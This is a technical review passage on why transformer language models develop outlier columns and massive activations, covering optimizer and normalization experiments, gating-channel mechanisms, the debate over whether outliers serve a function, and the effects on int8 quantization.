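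The Gemma-2-9B limit applies to the hidden state before normalization, but Dettmers and colleagues applied their threshold of 6 mostly to normalized values. The same six dimensions could hold a much larger share after normalization.

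## Evidence from training experiments and mechanism studies

Training experiments can explain why large values collect in single hidden dimensions, whereas counting and tracing only locate the values. Researchers change one part of the training setup and check whether the outlier columns still form. The best-supported explanation from these experiments involves the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Studies of trained models explain how particular weights turn a moderate input into a massive activation. Researchers still disagree about whether models need the outliers.

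### Why any particular dimension?

In most of a transformer, the choice of hidden dimensions is arbitrary. A block reads the hidden state $h$ by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. Take any rotation $R$, a matrix whose transpose $R^\top$ undoes it. Replacing $h$ with $hR$ and $W$ with $R^\top W$ gives

$$(hR)(R^\top W) = hW,$$

so the rotated model does the same computation with completely different columns. A random rotation would turn a single value of 2,000 into 4,096 values of around 31. Outlier columns therefore need a cause that treats columns individually.

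Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for that cause by elimination in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 hidden dimensions. They measured the kurtosis of each token's row, which rises when a few entries dominate:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

A randomly rotated row has a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution, while a row with one dominant entry can have a kurtosis close to $d$.

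Elhage and colleagues counted every column that exceeded 6 at any token in 128 passages, and found 20 to 60 per layer. Dettmers and colleagues used their recurrence rule on the GPT-2 model of the same width and found two outlier dimensions. The models differ, and Elhage and colleagues measured the hidden state before normalization, but the gap suggests that the recurrence rule can exclude many columns.

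LayerNorm seemed the likely cause of the outliers, since its gains act on each hidden dimension separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one gain for all dimensions, and the outliers were at least as strong. They then rotated a trained model to test whether rounding errors favour certain dimensions. The loss barely changed, so the trained model did not depend on its original basis.

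Finally, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the hidden state and the blocks. Both performed like the original. When all blocks shared one rotation, outliers disappeared from the hidden state but appeared in the rotated coordinates that the blocks used. The outliers almost vanished when each block had its own rotation. The columns therefore seem to emerge from many blocks using the same coordinates.

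#### How Adam treats columns differently

Elhage and colleagues were left with Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, as the main suspect. Adam updates each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_i$ is a running average of that weight's gradient, and $v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The division gives every weight its own step size.

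Adam's path depends on the coordinates that store the weights, unlike that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimizer. If the first gradient for two weights is (10, 0.1), SGD moves them in proportion to those numbers. Adam's first step divides each number by its own magnitude, so both weights move by the learning rate $\eta$. If the coordinates are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (7.0, 7.1), and Adam again moves both coordinates by $\eta$. In the original coordinates, this step moves the first weight by $1.41\eta$ and leaves the second unchanged.

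This gives Adam a way to favour columns, although Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion provisional. Caples and Neuhaus tested that conclusion in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each optimizer. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value with Adam and stayed at the normal value with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The experiment covers only one very small model, and Caples and Neuhaus leave open exactly how Adam pushes large values into columns.

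### OrthoAdam and a modified softmax

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Attention to Activation* that outlier columns have a different cause from another pattern, in which most tokens give much of their attention to the first token.

They trace the attention pattern to softmax. Because its weights must sum to 1, a token that needs nothing from the text must still attend somewhere, and the first token is the only one that every token can see. Their alternative, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

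$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{\exp(x_i)}{1+\sum_j \exp(x_j)}.$$

The attention weights can now sum to less than 1, so a token can attend to almost nothing. When Kaul and colleagues instead let the first ten tokens attend to one another, the fifth token received the most attention, which supports their explanation of the first token's special role.

The OrthoAdam optimizer targets the outlier columns. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. The model keeps its usual columns, but Adam no longer sets step sizes along them.

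Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a LLaMA2-style model with 130 million, each with a single normalization gain shared by all columns. The table shows the GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters, which had a perplexity between 22.7 and 23.1 in all four versions.

| Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest activation, other tokens | Cases where the first token gets most attention |
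|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 1,015 | 53% |
| Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 968 | 2% |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 433 | 42% |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 262 | 2% |

Softmax-1 nearly removes the attention pattern but does not affect the outlier columns at other tokens. OrthoAdam does roughly the reverse, so the attention pattern and the outlier columns are largely separate in this model.

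The LLaMA2-style model supports the separation less well. OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis at other tokens almost unchanged (169.5, compared with 170.0), and softmax-1 alone raised it to 181.2. Only the combination lowered it substantially, to 6.9. In that model, ordinary softmax was enough to keep the columns in place, though how is unclear.

#### The optimizer is not the only source

Kaul and colleagues measured the effect of each ingredient in shorter runs with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style model. All the versions below use softmax-1. They trained the SGD versions for eight times as many steps as the others.

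| Optimizer | Normalization gain | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per column (LayerNorm) | 26.5 | 244.7 | 649 |
| Adam | one for all columns | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| SGD with momentum | one for all columns | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| OrthoAdam | one for all columns | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |
| OrthoAdam | one per column (LayerNorm) | 26.6 | 188.4 | 515 |
| OrthoAdam | one per column (RMSNorm) | 26.7 | 380.9 | 737 |

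Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers such as Adam the primary cause of outlier columns, but their results suggest that Adam and per-column gains are each sufficient. Under Adam, outlier columns form even when all columns share one gain, as Elhage and colleagues also found. Under OrthoAdam, they form when each column has its own gain. Preventing them therefore requires removing both Adam and the per-column gains.

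Kurtosis can be low even if the large component remains. If the model has 768 columns, as GPT-2 does at this size, spreading a value of 432 roughly evenly across them would give entries with a typical size of about 16 and a maximum of around 50. OrthoAdam's largest activation of 44 is close to that maximum, so OrthoAdam may mostly have spread the same component over all the columns. SGD's largest activation of 18 is harder to explain this way.

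Spreading activation outliers across dimensions is enough to prevent most of the damage from quantization. With one int8 step size per tensor, quantization raised perplexity from 13.44 to 45.05 in the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model, but only from 13.33 to 13.45 in the model trained with OrthoAdam and softmax-1.

### Training choices that reduce outlier columns

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) varied the architecture and the optimizer in models of up to 7 billion parameters. To measure outliers, they computed the root mean square of each hidden dimension over all tokens, then the uncentred kurtosis of those values. This measure is 1 when all dimensions are equally large, and it responds mainly to dimensions that are large across tokens.

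Outlier columns formed under LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a version with no learned weights, which had the highest kurtosis. To test the role of normalization, He and colleagues built a block without the usual normalization layers. The block scales down what it adds to the hidden state, and it normalizes queries and keys so that attention doesn't collapse onto single tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, a model built this way reached a perplexity of 13.9, matching the standard design. At 7 billion, the two designs had similar loss, but average kurtosis stayed below 10 in the new design, compared with over 600 in the standard one.

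#### Why similar tokens go with outlier columns

He and colleagues connect outlier columns to how similar the tokens' rows are. For a table $X$ with $n$ tokens and $d$ columns, scaled so that its squared entries average 1,

$$n^2d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right side compares every pair of tokens, and it is largest when all rows point in the same direction. The left side has one term for unequal column sizes and another for correlations between columns. If the rows share a strong common component, at least one of these terms must increase.

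The formula also helps explain why the optimizer matters. Rotating the columns moves part of the total between the two terms on the left without changing the right side, so the same common component can appear as one very large column or as many correlated columns.

In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis and the average similarity between tokens peaked in the same layer at about the same point in training, with kurtosis above 1,000 and similarity above 0.8. This is a correlation, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't force outlier columns to form.

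#### Results for OPT-125M

Lower learning rates reduced outlier columns, as did a larger $\epsilon$, which makes Adam's step sizes more similar across parameters. Optimizers such as SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it learns during training, had the largest effect. Ahmadian and colleagues had varied four training settings but not the optimizer.

He and colleagues then trained versions of OPT-125M on books and Wikipedia, and converted the weights and activations to int8. The table lists the standard design first, then their block without the usual normalization. Within each design, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that SOAP uses the original $\epsilon$.

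| Design | Training change | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Standard | no dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 |
| Standard | higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Modified | none | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| Modified | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

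SOAP let the standard OPT design withstand int8 conversion without changing its architecture, and it also gave the best perplexity before conversion. Kurtosis predicts int8 damage only roughly. A larger $\epsilon$ lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, but int8 perplexity rose from 59.0 to 216.2 (standard deviation 87.5). The int8 results vary widely with the calibration text, so the order of the poor results means little.

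### From one input channel to a massive activation

Training experiments explain why large values line up with columns in general. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a trained model selects the specific columns that hold massive activations. Its main example is LLaMA-3.2-1B, whose massive activations start in the feed-forward block of layer 2.

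#### The trigger

Mao and colleagues fed the model random tokens and looked at the normalized rows entering that block. For the first token in one example, dimension 894 was 8.807 and every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. The other four tokens had values between −0.763 and 1.029 in the same dimension. They call dimension 894 the gating channel.

Given artificial rows of random numbers unrelated to any text, the block produced massive activations when the largest number was in dimension 894, but not when it was in dimension 0 or 1742.

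#### What the block does with it

The block's inner table has 8,192 units, and each unit has its own column in the down-projection matrix, which sets how strongly the unit writes to every hidden dimension. Suppose the gating channel holds a large value $x$. Each unit's gate branch is then roughly $x$ times a weight $a_j$, and its up branch is roughly $x$ times another weight $b_j$. Swish keeps the gate value if it is positive and brings it close to zero if it is negative. For a positive $x$, the output therefore approaches

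$$y \approx x^2\sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \begin{cases} a_j b_j \lVert w_j\rVert & \text{if } a_j>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $w_j$ is unit $j$'s column of the down projection and $\omega_j$ is that column scaled to length 1.

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, unit 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients $\alpha_j^2$, so the output is almost a multiple of that unit's column. A few entries in the column are far larger than the rest, and they determine which hidden dimensions become massive. These entries are weights, so the dimensions are the same for every text.

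As in the earlier account of LLaMA2-7B, squaring the gating channel's value limits the spike to a few tokens. LLaMA-3.2-1B's massive activations reach about 400 when the gating channel is near 8.8. The formula gives about 5.5 for a gating value of 1.029, although the approximation is poor for small inputs.

#### Six models

Mao and colleagues found a gating channel in each of six models. The table counts layers from one and dimensions from zero.

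| Model | Layer | Gating channel | Sign that triggers the spike | Dominant units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 1417 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 10411, 7890 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 11696, 1368 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0, 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 2427, 198 |

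The channel that triggers the spike can differ from the channels that become massive. In LLaMA2-7B, dimension 310 is the trigger, but the massive activations are in dimensions 1415 and 2533. The evidence that the dominant columns match the output is strongest for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Mao and colleagues included in the table only units whose columns closely resembled the measured output, so part of the match is due to this selection.

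Sun, Canziani and colleagues based their earlier explanation on the assumption that Swish leaves its input almost unchanged for the affected tokens, which doesn't hold in every model. When Mao and colleagues compared the gate values before and after Swish, the cosine similarity was 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The newer explanation also leads to a squared response and a fixed set of output dimensions, but doesn't need this assumption.

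#### What the gating channel does not control

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues overwrote the first token's gating value in LLaMA-3.2-1B and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. With the original value, the token received 89% of all attention. The share stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5 and fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below.

The first token therefore still attracted attention when its value in the channel was ordinary, such as 0. Either its other dimensions contribute, or a spike too small to count as massive is enough. A large value in the channel can trigger a spike, but the first token does not seem to depend on it alone. Mao and colleagues also do not explain why training selects one channel over another.

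### The layer where massive activations begin

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives a broader account of the same step. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's row resembles other rows until layer 7. There, the normalization before the feed-forward block makes the row much longer, because its values fall in dimensions with large gains. The feed-forward block then makes it longer still.

When the researchers removed the feed-forward block, raised values still appeared in the middle layers but faded with depth. When they removed the normalization instead, massive activations formed and persisted but were much smaller. The feed-forward block is therefore mainly responsible for massive activations, and the normalization gains control their size.

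They found a layer of this kind in ten models, ranging from layer 2 in Mistral-7B to layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Its location is less certain in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper places it at layer 6 in the base model and layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version, but Mao and colleagues find a spike at layer 2 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek built from Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also reports that Llama's first-token row keeps growing after normalization in later layers, so the starting layer may depend on the rule for choosing it.

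The direction of the first token's row barely changes between texts or across later layers. Attention blocks therefore compute nearly the same key from it each time, which makes the first token a fixed reference point for the other tokens. Strong attention to that token begins in the following layer.

The researchers tested whether the fixed direction limits the model by masking some of the first token's dimensions before attention. Masking the 10% of dimensions with the largest gains raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score on five tasks from 64.43% to 64.91%. Masking the dimensions with the largest activations instead lowered accuracy on one of these tasks, a set of science questions, from 86.69% to 29.10%. The small improvement is weak evidence that the direction is too rigid. The large drop fits Sun and colleagues' finding that models depend on massive activations.

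### Do the outliers have a function?

#### Outliers as a volume control

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that outliers let a model rescale its other activations. They use "residual sinks" to mean channel-wise outliers in the hidden state.

Under RMSNorm, enlarging one entry in a row shrinks all the others. The outlier would still dominate the result, but a tiny gain on its column can prevent this. In one of the team's models, the outlier is in dimension 304, where gains are as low as 0.004, while most gains are near 1.

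Let $r$ be the outlier's share of the row's length, and let $\epsilon$ be the ratio of its gain to the largest gain. Qiu and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{RMS}(\text{normalized row}) \le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}.$$

When $\epsilon$ is close to zero, raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the limit from about $0.87\,g_{\max}$ to $0.44\,g_{\max}$. The model can shrink the other entries by writing a larger number into one column.

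The result of Qiu and colleagues is compatible with that of Raman and colleagues, who found that large gains create outlier columns in LLaMA. Raman and colleagues examined activations after normalization, where a large gain can stretch an ordinary column, whereas Qiu and colleagues examined them before normalization, in columns that a small gain then suppresses.

The training experiments used models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens. Gated attention multiplies the output of attention by a learned factor and reduces massive activations. GatedNorm applies a similar factor after normalization.

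| Version | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, activations clipped at 100 | training failed | – |
| Standard, activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping the standard model's activations at 100 made training fail, so at least some of the values beyond that limit matter. With gated attention, clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, or about 0.3% in perplexity. These are single runs, and such a small difference is weak evidence about whether models need channel-wise outliers. A model with an explicit way to rescale formed smaller outliers and reached a lower loss, which is more persuasive.

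Qiu and colleagues also found channel-wise outliers in models without massive activations, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has a learned substitute for the first token's role in attention. Sun and colleagues found the two kinds of outlier in separate dimensions in LLaMA2. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, however, dimension 1423 has a massive activation at the first token and large activations at most other tokens, so outliers with separate causes can occur in the same dimension.

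In the 2026 talk abstract *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu calls outliers "essential mechanisms" for rescaling. The experiments support the narrower claim that rescaling helps training and that outliers are one way to do it. According to the paper, why models need rescaling is still an open question.

#### A protected answer channel

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested another possible explanation for outliers. The hidden state is both working space, which later layers may overwrite, and the source of the final answer. Massive activations might be a makeshift way to keep something stable in this shared space. If so, storing the answer separately should remove them.

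Vemula split the hidden state into a scratch table, which layers can write to and erase, and an answer table, which they can only add to. By the end of training, the model made its predictions from the answer table. He trained models with about 160 and 290 million parameters.

The outlier formed again in the answer table. In the model with 290 million parameters, dimension 22 stood out in both tables, and its value at the first token was 3.36 times its average over all tokens. A stronger penalty on adding to the answer table raised this ratio to 4.69. The largest column was 7.0 times the median column, compared with 28.3 times in the ordinary model.

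Vemula reads this as evidence that the outlier has a function, but copying could also explain much of it. Layers fill the answer table by adding a transformed version of the scratch table, and that transformation initially copies the values unchanged. An outlier in dimension 22 of one table would then reappear in dimension 22 of the other. The experiment kept the same optimizer throughout, so it can't test whether Adam causes the outliers.

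The ordinary 290-million-parameter model is an odd baseline for massive activations because its main outlier, dimension 828, followed the pattern of a channel-wise outlier. It was about as large at the first token as at other tokens (a ratio of 1.01). The larger models also predicted text worse than the smaller ones, with perplexities of about 56 and 41, which suggests that they needed more training.

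#### Distance from switching points

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) links massive activations to resistance against small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. A ReLU unit switches on or off when its weighted input crosses zero. A very large, stable activation can keep that input far from zero, so small changes are less likely to flip the unit.

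Massive activations and resistance to attack appeared together in simple image classifiers, vision transformers, a small GPT and Pythia-160M. In the small GPT, zeroing the four largest activations lowered the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59.38% to 1.95%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 57.30%. Zeroing the four largest also lowered accuracy from 63.48% to 25.98%. Large activations arose in image classifiers without attention, so they can form without a first token to attend to.

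### By-product or function

*S2D* (2026) instead argues, mainly from the optimizer studies, that the extreme magnitudes are preventable artifacts of AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay. It adds that the directions of the large components do carry meaning.

The two sides' experiments partly address different questions. Rotation experiments show that a model can train equally well without large values lined up along columns. They can't show that the model doesn't use a large shared component, because rotation keeps such a component but prevents kurtosis from detecting it. Zeroing experiments show that a finished model relies on its outliers, but not that training had to produce them, since a model can come to depend on a by-product of training.

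The results are consistent with each other if models benefit from a stable component or some other means of rescaling, and Adam or separate column gains encourage them to store that component in a few columns. OrthoAdam and SOAP provide the strongest evidence that the columns are unnecessary, since both suppress the outliers without worsening perplexity. The strongest evidence that the outliers serve a function is that they became smaller when GatedNorm provided rescaling directly.

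### Which explanations reach OPT

OPT is a hard test for these accounts, since its 6.7-billion-parameter version has LayerNorm gains of 1 and no gates.

| Study | Models tested | Does the explanation reach OPT-style models? |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | one 200M design, with LayerNorm or single-gain RMSNorm | Yes, since outliers formed without separate gains |
| Caples and Neuhaus | one 12M transformer | Probably, but at a tiny scale |
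| Kaul and colleagues | GPT-2 style up to 1.4B, LLaMA2 style at 130M | Yes, through the GPT-2-style models |
| He and colleagues | several designs up to 7B, including OPT-125M | Yes, directly |
| Mao and colleagues | six gated models | No, the squared response needs a gate |
| *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* | ten models with RMSNorm and gated blocks | No, its normalization step needs unequal gains |
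| Qiu and colleagues | RMSNorm models, mostly gated | Only in part |
| Vemula | RMSNorm models at 160M and 290M | Untested |
| Fahradyan and colleagues | image models, a small GPT, Pythia-160M | Possibly, since Pythia also has LayerNorm and plain blocks |

The rescaling account only partly explains OPT's outliers. A large entry still shrinks the others during normalization, but a gain of 1 can't then suppress the outlier, so it enters the next weight matrix at full size, where int8 rounding causes damage. The optimizer account avoids this problem because Adam favours certain columns whatever the gains are. However, direct evidence for it in OPT's own design is still limited to 125 million parameters, far below the sizes at which OPT's outliers became well known.
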